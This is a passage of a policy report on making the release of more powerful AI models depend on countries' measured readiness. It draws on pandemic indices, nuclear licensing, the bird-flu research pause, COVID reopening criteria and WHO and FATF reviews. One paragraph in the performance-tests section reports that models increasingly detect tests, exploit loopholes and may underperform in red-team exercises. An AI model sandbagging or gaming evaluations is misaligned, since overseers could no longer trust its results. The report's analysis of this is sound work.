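A simple count like this gives every study equal weight, and many of the early ones had two serious problems. First, countries with better health systems count more of their dead. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* that high-income countries reported 74.6% of their COVID-19 deaths up to the end of 2021, while sub-Saharan Africa reported 8.8%. If two countries with those reporting rates each lost 1,000 people per million, one would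 report 746 deaths per million and the other 88, so the better-prepared country would appear to have done more than eight times worse. Second, rich countries have older populations, and COVID-19 was far deadlier for old people.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected without a pandemic, and compared them with how many people would have died if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate:

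mortality ratio = excess deaths / Σ (US death rate in age group *i* × people in age group *i*)

In a hypothetical example, a young country with 10,000 excess deaths would have a ratio of 2 if 5,000 were expected at American rates. An older country with 20,000 excess deaths and 40,000 expected would have a ratio of 0.5, despite having twice as many excess deaths.

The correlation between the index and excess deaths was +0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it, the direction the index's designers would have hoped for. With national income also held constant, each additional five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a world average of 1.79.

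This is the best evidence in the index's favour, but it is fragile. The link disappeared when the researchers used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization (WHO) or *The Economist*, which they point out rely more heavily on reported deaths. They preferred estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which has to model deaths in countries with poor records. If the model uses factors that resemble the index's indicators, part of the link could come from the model itself. Some of the researchers also worked for NTI, which helps produce the index. The 2024 study by Ledesma and colleagues found a similar result for the first months of the pandemic, when a 10% higher score was associated with 15.7% fewer age-adjusted deaths after 100 days, but it also relied on IHME estimates.

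In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) also used IHME estimates for 177 countries and corrected for age and under-reporting. They found no meaningful link between the index and either the infection rate or the share of infected people who died. Unlike the Ledesma teams, they studied these two outcomes separately and adjusted them for many other factors, such as altitude and body weight. Trust between people was a better predictor. In their model, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust would have reduced infections worldwide by about 40%, provided that trust itself caused the difference. The teams reached opposite conclusions from much the same data, so the answer evidently depends a great deal on how the data are analysed.

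Whether the index appears to predict outcomes also depends on when researchers check it. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, examined the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom. The correlation between the index and deaths per person was +0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. A regulator would therefore have rejected the index in the first months but kept it after waiting a year.

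A gate would often have to distinguish between similar countries, which is where the index performs worst. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, followed 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Across all of them, higher scores were associated with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When the researchers compared advanced economies only with one another and emerging economies only with one another, the association weakened and in most years was no longer significant. The index may therefore have mainly measured wealth and stable institutions. The two groups were small enough that a modest effect could have gone undetected, but other comparisons of similar places also found little evidence that such indices predict outcomes. A 2020 study of OECD countries reached the conclusion stated in its title, *The Global Health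 Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*. Boyce (2023), in *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes*, tested two other indices on American states over three periods of 2020 and found only one significant link with lower excess mortality.

The PHCC, a New Zealand public health group, reports that higher scores strongly predicted lower excess mortality in non-island places but had no meaningful relationship with it on islands. A general index may give little credit for an island's ability to close its borders.

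Even the favourable correlation of −0.39 would be a poor basis for a decision about one country. If scores and outcomes both follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen countries would have the lower mortality ratio about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The component scores are more informative than the overall score. In the study by Ledesma and colleagues, government effectiveness correlated at −0.60 with the mortality ratio, while the score for emergency response operations had almost no correlation with it. The United States had the highest overall score, but among 57 high-income countries it ranked 30th for its risk environment and 41st for its mortality ratio. Regulators could consider government effectiveness before deciding whether to permit a model, but few governments could become more effective during a delay of several months.

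### Known diseases and new ones

A Joint External Evaluation is a voluntary review in which a country and outside experts score its defences against disease from 1 to 5 in 19 areas. WHO created it to help countries track their own progress, not to compare countries. Haider and colleagues found that these scores, like the Global Health Security Index, correlated positively with early COVID-19 deaths (+0.37).

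Higher Joint External Evaluation scores were associated with fewer deaths from familiar diseases, but not from COVID-19. *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* (Jain, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) compared 91 countries, adjusting for age, income, access to health care and other factors. Each extra percentage point on the evaluation went with about 3% fewer deaths from communicable diseases in 2019. For COVID-19, higher scores went with more deaths after three months and had no significant link with deaths after six or twelve months. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that, across 96 countries, higher scores went with fewer deaths from influenza and pneumonia but did not predict the share of COVID-19 patients who died. It adjusted for age and urbanisation but not income, so national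 wealth may explain some of the influenza result.

Jain and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Doctors already had tests and treatments for the familiar diseases, whereas COVID-19 required countries to build a testing system of unprecedented size. Politicians also made many of the decisions that health agencies would normally make. The evaluation mostly records whether a policy or system exists, which is weak evidence of how well it works at the speed and scale of a pandemic.

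A country's readiness for a more powerful AI model would be harder to measure than its readiness for familiar threats, because the criterion concerns attacks that only the new model makes possible. The country's record against ordinary viruses or last year's hackers may be a poor guide to how well it would handle those attacks.

### Combining several defences into one score

Suppose a country's five defences score 90, 90, 90, 90 and 20 out of 100, and the regulator permits more powerful models at an overall score of 70. Whether the country meets that threshold depends on how the regulator combines the five scores.

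| Method | Combined score | Does the gate open? | Lowest fifth score that would open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (add the scores and divide by five) | 76 | Yes | 0 |
| Geometric mean (multiply the scores and take the fifth root) | About 67 | No | About 26 |
| Minimum | 20 | No | 70 |

Under the mean, the country would pass even if its fifth defence scored zero, because the other four would still bring the average to 72. The geometric mean penalises a weak score more heavily, but the country could still pass by raising its fifth defence from 20 to 26. Only the minimum requires that defence to reach 70. The overall Global Health Security Index is a weighted average, and researchers usually summarise a Joint External Evaluation by averaging the scores for its 19 areas.

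The right method depends on whether an attacker must get through every defence or only one. Suppose each score is the percentage chance that a defence stops an attack, and that the defences work independently. If an attacker must get through all five, the attack succeeds only 0.008% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8). If each defence guards a different way in and the attacker can choose the weakest, the attack succeeds 80% of the time. A hospital's firewall and its staff's ability to spot an intruder are successive barriers, so one can partly make up for the other. Hospitals and water companies are separate targets, so excellent security at one doesn't protect the other.

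For separate targets, the minimum is therefore the natural choice, but it is very sensitive to measurement error. Suppose all five defences deserve a score of 75 and the measurement error for each has a standard deviation of 10 points. The country would pass about 87% of the time under the mean but only about 16% of the time under the minimum, because one measurement that comes out too low is enough to fail it. A regulator who uses the minimum has to measure each defence precisely, which usually requires more than a questionnaire.

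### Gaming the measure

People have more incentive to inflate a score when more depends on it. The closest evidence comes from the scores that governments give themselves each year under WHO's health regulations. *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by WHO staff, compares these scores with external evaluations from the same year. Across 108 pairs of assessments from 93 countries, governments rated themselves an average of 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than the external evaluators did. The gap fell from 20 points in 2016–2017 to 6 in 2022–2023, as WHO revised both questionnaires.

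Agreement was worst for countries with scores between 40 and 80, a range that would include a pass mark of 70. With the average gap, a country that deserved 60 would give itself 73 and pass. Part of the gap comes from differences between the questionnaires, so it doesn't prove that officials were dishonest. But no product release depended on those scores. If one did, officials who wanted their companies to have a new model quickly would have a reason to score their country too high, and officials who wanted to keep the model out could score it too low.

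External assessors remove some of the bias, but a government can still improve its score without improving its defences. If the measure counts emergency plans, a ministry can write one and never fund it. If it counts the percentage of computers with current patches, a hospital can leave its oldest machines off the inventory.

### Indices compared with performance tests

In a performance test, people carry out the task that matters. In an unannounced exercise, inspectors might send a laboratory a harmless but unfamiliar microbe, or place an order under a false name, as in tests of DNA screening. A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission. A stress test estimates how a specified severe shock, such as the loss of every hospital network in a region, would affect everything that depends on the disrupted systems. The table compares these methods with an index. Its entries are judgements,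 since nobody appears to have compared all four methods on the same defences.

| Method | Validity | Cost | How people could game it | When the result goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Indirect, and weak for new threats | Low | Adopting plans and laws that change little | As soon as attackers can do something new |
| Unannounced exercise | Direct, but only for the task tested | Moderate | Tip-offs, or extra staff when an inspection seems likely | When staff or equipment change |
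| Red team | Direct, if the attackers are as good as real ones | High | Hiring a weak team or putting fragile systems off limits | When a much stronger model appears |
| Stress test | Good for knock-on effects, if the assumptions are right | Moderate to high | Choosing a mild scenario | When organisations come to depend on different systems |

AI is progressing so fast that out-of-date measurements of readiness are a serious problem. The first two editions of the Global Health Security Index were two years apart, covering 2019 and 2021. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept growing at the rate AISI estimated in February, it would increase about 34-fold in two years. A hospital's success in repelling a red team at the start of that period would be very weak evidence about its defences at the end.

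Holding exercises is not enough to show that a country is ready. The Global Health Security Index has an indicator for exercising response plans, and Ledesma and colleagues found no significant link between that indicator and COVID-19 deaths. The index relies on public information, so the indicator probably reflects whether a country held exercises more than how well it performed in them. A regulator would need the exercise results, including the failures, but governments have good security reasons not to publish those.

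Using AI as the attacker in a red-team exercise could also make the hospital appear safer than it is, because a new model might perform below its ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. Inspectors could reduce the risk of a misleading result by having skilled people attack the same network and by checking whether the model did much worse in the exercise than on comparable tasks.

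The methods work best together. An index is cheap enough to cover every country, and inspectors can use it to decide where to look first. Australia's figure of 15%, for example, would be a good reason to send red teams to its government departments. The regulator could then base its decision on what the red teams managed to do.

### What a yes-or-no decision needs

A regulator that uses a readiness measure to permit or block more powerful models needs to know how often the measure gives the wrong result. Suppose that 30 of 100 countries are ready. A measure that passes 90% of the ready countries and 20% of the unready ones would pass 27 ready countries and 14 unready ones, so about a third of the countries that passed would be unready. If the measure passed only 5% of the unready countries, that share would fall to about 11%.

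The studies of the Global Health Security Index mostly report correlations and regression coefficients, which give neither of these error rates. To estimate them, researchers would first have to define coping well, for example as keeping the mortality ratio below 1, and then check how often each possible pass mark sorted countries correctly. They could do this now for COVID-19. There are no outcomes to compare for attacks using a model that doesn't exist yet, so a regulator would have to rely on performance tests that resemble those attacks as closely as possible.

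The measure must also specify what the country is supposed to be ready for. As in the first hospital example, a hospital's patching speed can protect it completely from a slow model and leave it exposed to a fast one, but its score on a general index would be the same in both cases. A stockpile of smallpox vaccine is an excellent defence against a model that helps people recreate smallpox, but may be useless against one that helps them design something else.

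For cyberattacks, a regulator can state the capability in terms inspectors can test, such as the time a model needs to produce a working attack or its success rate against a defended network. Biology has no comparable test score, so the regulator could specify an outbreak instead. Suppose the outbreak begins with 300 infections and doubles in size every five days. A country that took the full 15 days allowed by the 7-1-7 target would have 2,400 infections by the time it completed its first response. If a more capable model helped someone make a pathogen that doubled every three days, the same country would have 9,600 infections after the same 15 days.

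## Earlier cases in which permission depended on preparedness

Governments and scientists used readiness criteria before anyone proposed them for AI. American regulators applied them to nuclear power plants, virologists applied them to experiments on bird flu, and in 2020 the White House and the World Health Organization (WHO) published criteria for ending COVID-19 lockdowns. In each case, waiting became expensive or inconvenient for somebody, and people began to dispute, reinterpret or ignore the criteria.

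### Nuclear power and the Shoreham plant

Before 1979, American nuclear regulators gave little thought to protecting people outside a plant, because they expected good engineering to make an off-site emergency unlikely. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that year changed their minds. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1988) reports that Congress ordered it in 1980 to make an adequate emergency plan a condition of an operating licence.

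The resulting rule, *Emergency plans* in the Code of Federal Regulations, bars the NRC from giving a new reactor an operating licence unless it finds "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. Sixteen standards set out what this involves. The plant and the local authorities need enough staff to respond at any hour, a way to warn everyone within about ten miles, estimates of how long an evacuation would take, and medical care for injured people who are contaminated. They must also hold regular exercises and correct any faults they reveal. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) reviews the state and local plans, while the NRC reviews the operator's plan and makes the final decision.

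The NRC's emergency planning requirement is a true readiness criterion, since a perfectly built reactor can fail it. But the NRC never set a numerical threshold, such as a maximum evacuation time or radiation dose, and wrote that there was "no uniform 'passing grade'" beyond adequacy. It judged each plant separately, which let it account for local roads and weather but also left more room for dispute.

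The longest argument was over Shoreham, a plant that the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) built in Suffolk County, New York. In 1970, the county executive urged federal officials to license its construction. In 1982, the county began writing the best emergency plan it could, but its officials came to believe that evacuating Long Island would be impossible. The county then asked the NRC to end the licensing case, arguing that the necessary preparedness "does not and will not exist". According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, New York State agreed not to impose a plan on the county, because the state could not protect the public on its own. LILCO wrote its own plan instead.

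The county could not license reactors, but the licence depended on work that only the county and the state could do properly, which gave them something close to a veto. ELR's *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy v. Suffolk, County of* (1987) reports that in March 1987 a federal appeals court held that the county's refusal to take part in planning was lawful.

Whether the county was abusing this power depends on whether an evacuation could have worked. A senior NRC official blamed the emergency-planning problems entirely on the refusal of state and local governments to participate. LoGrande (1987), the new county executive, replied that the cause was the decision to build a nuclear plant in the wrong place. If he was right, the criterion worked as intended, because it kept a plant from running where nobody could protect the people living nearby.

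By refusing to take part, the county withheld its own preparation and made it hard to settle whether preparation was possible, because its participation would have provided the best evidence. The NRC required an exercise as well as a plan, and local officials typically took part, as Roberts noted in *Shoreham Nuclear Plant* (1986), a White House memo. FEMA was reluctant to judge any plan without their participation because it would have to guess too much, and GAO describes how FEMA's reviews of Shoreham ended without a finding.

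The hospital criterion for AI has the same weakness, because inspectors need the staff's cooperation and the country fails if two hospitals in the sample fail. If a refusal counted as a failure, two hospitals that wanted the government to buy them new equipment could block a model nationwide by turning inspectors away. A law giving inspectors the right to enter would help, but it couldn't make the staff do their best.

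### How the regulator weakened the veto

The NRC changed its rule in December 1987. If state or local governments refuse to take part, an operator can now submit its own plan. The NRC judges that plan against the same 16 standards, with allowances for whatever the operator cannot do without those governments. Under what it calls the "realism doctrine", the NRC may presume that officials would do their best in a real emergency and would generally follow the operator's plan.

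The change was unpopular, and the NRC received about 11,500 individual letters and 27,000 form letters on the proposal. But the House of Representatives voted 261 to 160 against an amendment that would have stopped the NRC from applying the new rule to Shoreham and to Seabrook, a New Hampshire plant with a similar dispute.

The NRC reasonably expected that even a county official who opposes a plant would try to save people if it leaked radiation. But officials who mean well still need practice, which made the five-step response in the earlier example far more reliable. The NRC accepted that an operator's plan was unlikely to protect people as well as one with full state and local participation, but argued that it could still be adequate.

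Seabrook received its full licence in 1990. The NRC had licensed Shoreham in 1989, but by then LILCO had agreed to let a state agency take over the plant for one dollar. Shoreham never supplied any electricity, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74* puts its cost at more than $5 billion over 22 years. The rule change had removed the county's legal obstacle, but the political opposition behind it remained.

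Much of that waste came from checking readiness last. By the time anyone seriously asked whether Long Island could be evacuated, LILCO had nearly finished the plant and had a strong incentive to insist that evacuation was possible. Companies can now apply for a combined licence to build and operate a reactor, which requires the emergency-planning finding at the outset. They can also have a complete emergency plan assessed when they apply for site approval. An AI regulator could similarly assess the readiness of hospitals and DNA suppliers before a developer pays for a large training run. Once the model is finished, the developer loses potential sales every day it waits, so it will press harder for a lenient standard.

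The NRC was also more patient with plants that were already running. The 1980 rule required state and local plans for these plants too, but if the NRC finds emergency preparedness inadequate, the operator has four months to correct the problem before the NRC must decide whether to shut down the reactor, whereas a serious fault in the emergency cooling system would justify an immediate shutdown. An AI regulator could easily allow similar delays, even though models can improve greatly in four months.

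The nuclear rule lets an operator load fuel and run tests at up to 5% of full power before anyone approves the off-site emergency plans. This resembles letting a developer use a model internally before society is ready for its release. However, the power limit makes the reactor much less dangerous during testing, while a developer can use a model internally at its full ability. OpenAI's July break-in happened during this kind of internal testing.

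The off-site requirements also don't apply to a reactor whose main emergency zone ends at the site boundary. An AI developer could similarly argue that its safeguards are good enough that the world's defences don't matter, which was roughly Anthropic's position when it released Fable 5. This argument is harder to verify for a model than for a reactor, because nobody can draw a boundary around the people a model might harm.

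The nuclear rule works as well as it does mainly because it covers a defined area. Regulators know which towns lie within ten miles of a reactor, which officials would have to evacuate them, and that the reactor will be no more powerful next year. An AI regulator has to consider every organisation that an attacker could reach, and a finding of readiness can become outdated when another developer releases a better model.

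### The halt on bird-flu experiments

In late 2011, a US advisory board reviewed two papers in which scientists had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. It did not pass easily between people, but the experiments suggested that it might gain that ability.

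In January 2012, the lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work, describe their safety measures and let governments review their policies, according to Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) in *Transmission studies resume for avian flu*. National rules therefore had to be ready, but no country had to stockpile vaccines or show that it could contain an outbreak.

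On 23 January 2013, 40 researchers declared an end to a year-long halt in research on modified H5N1 viruses, but they told colleagues not to restart in countries that had not yet decided on conditions for the research. CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports that the researchers considered the Netherlands, China and, in principle, other EU countries ready. Canada had approved the work in laboratories with the highest level of containment. The United States and Japan were still reviewing their policies.

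The researchers therefore applied the criterion country by country, so no single government could hold up the rest. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team, said they had not waited for the United States because nobody knew how long it would take. The American delay still affected some research abroad, because *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* also excluded US-funded work in other countries. Fouchier could restart some of his work soon, but only the part that the US National Institutes of Health did not fund. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the other team, in Wisconsin, had to wait. The US health department published its funding conditions on 21 February, 29 days after the halt ended.

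A government that controls something developers need, such as money or advanced chips, could use it in the same way to impose a readiness criterion abroad. But letting each country decide for itself also allowed standards to differ. Canada, for example, required stricter containment than the researchers thought necessary. If a virus escaped from a laboratory in a country that had passed, it could spread to countries that had not, much as a customer of a careless DNA supplier could start an outbreak anywhere.

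The same people who wanted to resume the research judged that the conditions had been met. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible" and objected that nobody had independently assessed the risks and benefits. An editorial in *Nature* agreed that such an assessment was still missing, though it credited the halt with bringing more scrutiny to the researchers' claims and safety measures. The aims were so vague that a government could satisfy them by finishing a policy review, even if no inspector had visited a laboratory.

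Incidents at leading US government laboratories in 2014 showed how much a written policy can leave out. The laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, contaminated cultures of a mild flu virus with H5N1, and found forgotten vials of smallpox. None of these incidents involved creating a new pandemic virus, but they happened at laboratories that should have had the best procedures in the country.

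In October 2014, the White House paused federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, except research urgently needed for public health or national security. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, and the health department published its framework in December 2017, 38 months later. That was more than three times as long as the researchers' own earlier halt, which was planned for 60 days and overran by ten months. Because the federal pause could end only when officials finished the policy, a readiness criterion for AI would need deadlines for the government as well as the developer.

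Stopping was easier for the virologists than it would be for AI companies. There were only about 40 of them, they needed specialised laboratories, they relied mostly on public money, and they lost no customers. But while the experiments were on hold, *Nature* and *Science* published the two papers in full, in May and June 2012. Michael Osterholm, a member of the US advisory board, warned when the halt ended that less careful laboratories or terrorists might use the details. The pause could not recall what was already public, and an AI developer that stopped training new models but published the weights of its latest one would leave the same problem.

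### Reopening after the first COVID-19 lockdowns

On 16 April 2020, WHO and the White House each published criteria for lifting COVID-19 restrictions (WHO's date is from its annex *Public health criteria to adjust public health and social measures*, 2020). WHO wanted countries to control transmission and have enough capacity to "identify, isolate, test and treat all cases" (WHO Europe, *Strengthening and adjusting public health measures throughout the COVID-19 transition phases*). UN News (2020) described WHO's criteria as something for countries "to consider", so each government judged its own readiness.

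The White House's *Opening Up America Again* set criteria for American states to meet before reopening. A state was supposed to have 14 days of falling reports of flu-like and COVID-like symptoms, and 14 days of falling cases or a falling share of positive tests. Its hospitals had to be able to treat every patient without resorting to crisis care. States were also responsible for testing, supplying protective equipment and being able to expand intensive care. They were to meet the reopening criteria again before each of two further phases, and to go back a phase if infections rebounded.

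President Trump said that states "must" meet the benchmarks, but the White House document left their use to the governors' discretion. By 4 May, 18 days later, 27 states had eased their restrictions. *Lifting Social Distancing Measures in America*, by the health-policy research organisation KFF, found that only nine of the 27 met its metrics, which were stricter than the White House's. KFF's state-by-state figures give very different totals under other readings.

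| Reading of the 14-day trend | States that passed, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Cases or the share of positive tests fell | 20 |
| The same, but a falling share of positive tests counts only if testing did not decline (closest to the White House's wording) | 19 |
| Both fell | 12 |
| Both fell, and no more than 10% of tests were positive | 9 |

Eight states had reopened without meeting the federal trend criterion on the closest reading, and 18 had on KFF's reading. A few days later, *AP analysis* (Smith, Forster and Cassidy, 2020) counted 17 states nationwide without the required trend and named ten of them that had reopened or were about to. Those ten include Alabama, Missouri and Oklahoma, which had passed KFF's stricter test. The two analyses used different dates, and the White House had never explained how to calculate a downward trend.

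*Development of the United States Environmental Protection Agency's Facilities Status Dashboard* describes how the agency turned the White House's COVID-19 reopening criteria into statistical tests for its own buildings, using three-day averages and a fixed standard for what counted as a real decline. Nobody required the states to use similar tests. Utah followed a colour-coded plan that it had begun before the White House published its criteria, and the National Governors Association's *Summary of Public Health Criteria in Reopening Plans* (2020) lists no gating criteria for Alaska.

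These counts also cover only the trend in infections. They leave out whether hospitals could cope with a surge, which is the measure most like a readiness criterion for AI. KFF noted that few of the 27 states were testing enough people to consider reopening, so more states were probably unprepared in some respect than the counts show.

Governors were under enormous pressure to reopen, as more than 33 million Americans had applied for unemployment benefits and businesses were collapsing every day. Nebraska's governor dismissed his state's rising case count as a result of more testing, although the share of positive tests was rising too. In Arizona, a university team found that, of the options it had modelled, only waiting until the end of May would avoid a dramatic increase in cases. The state health department told the team to pause its work as the governor prepared to reopen within days,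 according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *What We're Reading* (2020). The team depended on the government whose decision it was assessing, which is a good reason to keep an AI inspectorate independent of both ministers and developers.

### What happened after the states reopened

Hospitalization data suggest that reopening did harm. *US Trends in COVID-19–Associated Hospitalization and Mortality Rates Before and After Reopening* (Gupta, Georgiou and colleagues, 2021) covers 47 states from April to July 2020. The number of COVID-19 patients in hospital was roughly flat before reopening. Four weeks afterwards, it had risen by an estimated 27 per 100,000 people (plausible range 8 to 45). The change in the death trend was not statistically significant. *Influences of reopening businesses and social venues* attributes about 130 to 165 additional cases per 100,000 people in Texas to reopening orders.

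Neither result shows that meeting the criteria would have prevented the harm. Gupta and colleagues compared gradual reopenings with immediate ones and did not separate states that met the criteria from states that didn't. They found that hospitalisations rose more in the states that reopened gradually. Those states had about twice as many patients per person to begin with, so the difference is probably due more to which states chose to reopen gradually than to the effect of doing so.

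Ligo, Mahoney and colleagues (2021) come closer to testing the reopening criteria in *Relationship among state reopening policies, health outcomes and economic recovery*. New York and Michigan reopened when new infections were well below their peak and still falling. Arizona and California reopened when new infections were at or near their highest levels so far, and infections there then climbed sharply. This fits the idea behind the criteria, but four states chosen as illustrations are weak evidence. Florida passed KFF's test and still had a severe outbreak that summer.

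Reopening early seems to have brought little economic gain. In five states that reopened in late April, card spending recovered by 1.2 percentage points more than the 8.0-point recovery elsewhere. Ligo and colleagues describe this as a 15% greater recovery, though the effect was not statistically significant with state-level instead of county-level data. A short wait might therefore have cost less in consumer spending than the governors feared.

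States began reopening without meeting the White House's conditions in less than three weeks. Shoreham's owner faced a binding rule and spent years in hearings, and the NRC had to propose a change publicly, answer objections and defend it in Congress before relaxing the standard. Legal force didn't shield the nuclear criterion from pressure, but it made the retreat slow and visible. AI companies' voluntary promises about pacing lack that legal protection.

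A readiness criterion for AI might face less public pressure than the reopening criteria did. Lockdowns put people out of work and disrupted their daily lives, whereas people could keep using existing models while a new one was delayed. Most of the pressure would come from developers, their investors and governments worried about rivals, which are fewer in number than the general public but better organised.

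Mistakes could be harder to correct with AI models, however. A governor who reopened too early could see hospital beds filling within weeks and close the bars again, as several did that summer. A regulator who allowed a developer to publish a model's weights too early might not learn of the harm for months, and would have no way to take the weights back.

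## Who would judge readiness across countries

During the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, American governors decided whether their own states were ready to reopen, and several reopened without meeting the federal criteria. A government judging its own country's readiness for a new AI model would face a similar temptation to go ahead before meeting the criteria. The other possible judges are the companies that develop the models, officials from other countries acting as peer reviewers, and an international body with its own inspectors.

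A useful judge must know the country's defences, have little stake in the result and finish the assessment before its findings go out of date. Governments and companies must also be willing to accept unwelcome findings from that judge, which is what "legitimacy" means in the table. Its entries are rough judgements.

| Judge | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country's own government | Good on defences, poor on unreleased models | Low | Weeks to months | High at home, low abroad |
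| AI developers | Good on models, poor on defences | Low | Days to weeks | Low |
| Officials from other countries | Good, if the country opens its records | Moderate | Six to 18 months | High among countries that take part |
| An international inspectorate | Good, once it has trained its staff | High, if its funding is secure | Months, if countries let it in | High, if a treaty creates it |

### Governments and developers

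A health ministry can count its own respirators within weeks, but it may report too many. In 2015, when Ebola threatened to spread from West Africa, WHO sent teams to check whether other countries were prepared. *Joint External Evaluation* (Bell, Tappero and colleagues, 2017) compares what the teams found in the Eastern Mediterranean region with what governments there had reported. Governments reported contingency plans for airports, ports and border crossings in 84% of the countries, but the teams found them in only 30%. Every government reported a committee to coordinate its ministries, but the teams found such committees in only a quarter of the countries. The self-reports and the visits had different purposes, so these gaps may overstate how much governments exaggerated.

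Governments can be more candid about their own readiness when little depends on what they report. The International Health Regulations gave them until 2012 to build basic defences against disease, and by 2016 only a third reported that they had done so. More might have claimed success if a product release had depended on their reports.

Gandhi and colleagues point out that governments are better placed to collect data on preparedness, while developers see new capabilities first and know how people use them. A hospital inspector can't tell whether updating within three days is fast enough without knowing how quickly the next model can produce an attack. Developers therefore have to supply evidence regardless of who makes the decision.

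Whether AI companies should also make the decision was part of a wider dispute in September 2026, after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they became inconvenient. Banks tolerate supervisors in their offices because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Without such requirements and penalties, Karpf expects outside evaluators to be outmatched or to apply for jobs at the company they evaluate, which may pay five times as much.

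His objection is about checking models, but it applies even more strongly to judging countries. A developer would lose a market for each country it found unready. Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell in the week the two companies' leaders endorsed a slowdown. Martin thinks this pressure discourages caution even if the leaders are sincere. Citizens of an unready country would also be unable to vote out a company that had misjudged how ready their hospitals were.

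### How WHO's evaluations work

Countries already let outsiders judge their defences against disease. WHO approved the Joint External Evaluation in February 2016, after a review committee urged it to combine governments' self-assessments with peer review.

A government starts the process by writing to WHO and scoring itself in 19 areas, such as laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency planning. WHO then assembles a team of about eight to 12 experts from government agencies, universities and international organisations. The team spends a week in the country, where it discusses each area with local officials and visits sites. The team and the officials agree on the scores and choose three to five priorities for each area. The team that went to Vanuatu in June 2025 had 11 experts from nine countries, according to WHO's *Joint external evaluation of the International Health Regulations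 (2005) core capacities* (2026).

WHO publishes the report, and the government is supposed to turn it into a national plan with costs. A bad score brings no penalty, and it can attract help. WHO runs a website that shows donors where the gaps are, and some countries have formed partnerships to give others technical support.

This gentle approach has attracted many volunteers. WHO's *Joint External Evaluation* page lists 193 missions to 126 countries, but only 105 reports. Even the United States hosted one in September 2024, and ThePrint reports that the evaluators praised the country's transparency. But the health regulations bind 196 countries, so about 70 have never had an evaluation, and WHO can't make them accept one.

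Joint scoring by local officials and visiting assessors works well when the aim is improvement, since the officials can correct the assessors' mistakes and are more likely to act on findings they helped write. It would work badly for deciding whether to permit a new model, because officials who wanted their companies to have the model would have a strong reason to bargain for a pass, and assessors who needed their agreement would find it hard to refuse.

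The reports also take a long time to appear. WHO published its *Joint external evaluation of the International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities* (2025) for the Cook Islands in November 2025, six months after the visit, and Vanuatu's report took nine months. If a review of cyber defences took nine months to publish, and models kept improving at the rate AISI estimated in February, the hacking tasks they could complete would be almost four times as long by the time it came out.

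### How the FATF's evaluations work

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, runs a much tougher peer review. According to its *More about mutual evaluations*, a country counts as compliant only if it can demonstrate its compliance to the other members.

The FATF's president appoints the assessors, and the country has no say. Under the current procedures (FATF, 2024), a team usually has five or six experts, including at least one each from law, finance and law enforcement. They first check the country's laws against 40 recommendations, which takes about four months. Then they visit the country to find out whether its system produces results in 11 areas. The assessment of results used to matter less, but the FATF found that having the right laws was not enough. The indices discussed earlier have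 the same weakness as a review of laws alone when they give credit for a plan that nobody has tested.

The country can comment on the draft and meet the assessors to dispute it, and usually three reviewers from other countries check the work. The assessors then propose ratings to a meeting of all FATF members. Changing a rating requires consensus, and the country under review has no vote. Any other member can therefore block a change, which prevents an ally from raising the country's rating alone but could also let a hostile government keep a mistaken rating in place. The FATF usually publishes the report about two months later.

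The FATF refers a country for special review if its results cross either of two numerical thresholds: low effectiveness in six or more of the 11 areas, or serious shortfalls on 15 or more of the 40 recommendations. The country usually gets a year to fix the main problems. If it doesn't, and its financial system is large enough to matter internationally, it has to agree to a timetable and goes on a public "grey list". The worst cases go on a "black list". Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that in October the FATF was still urging its members to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and to examine transactions with Burma more closely.

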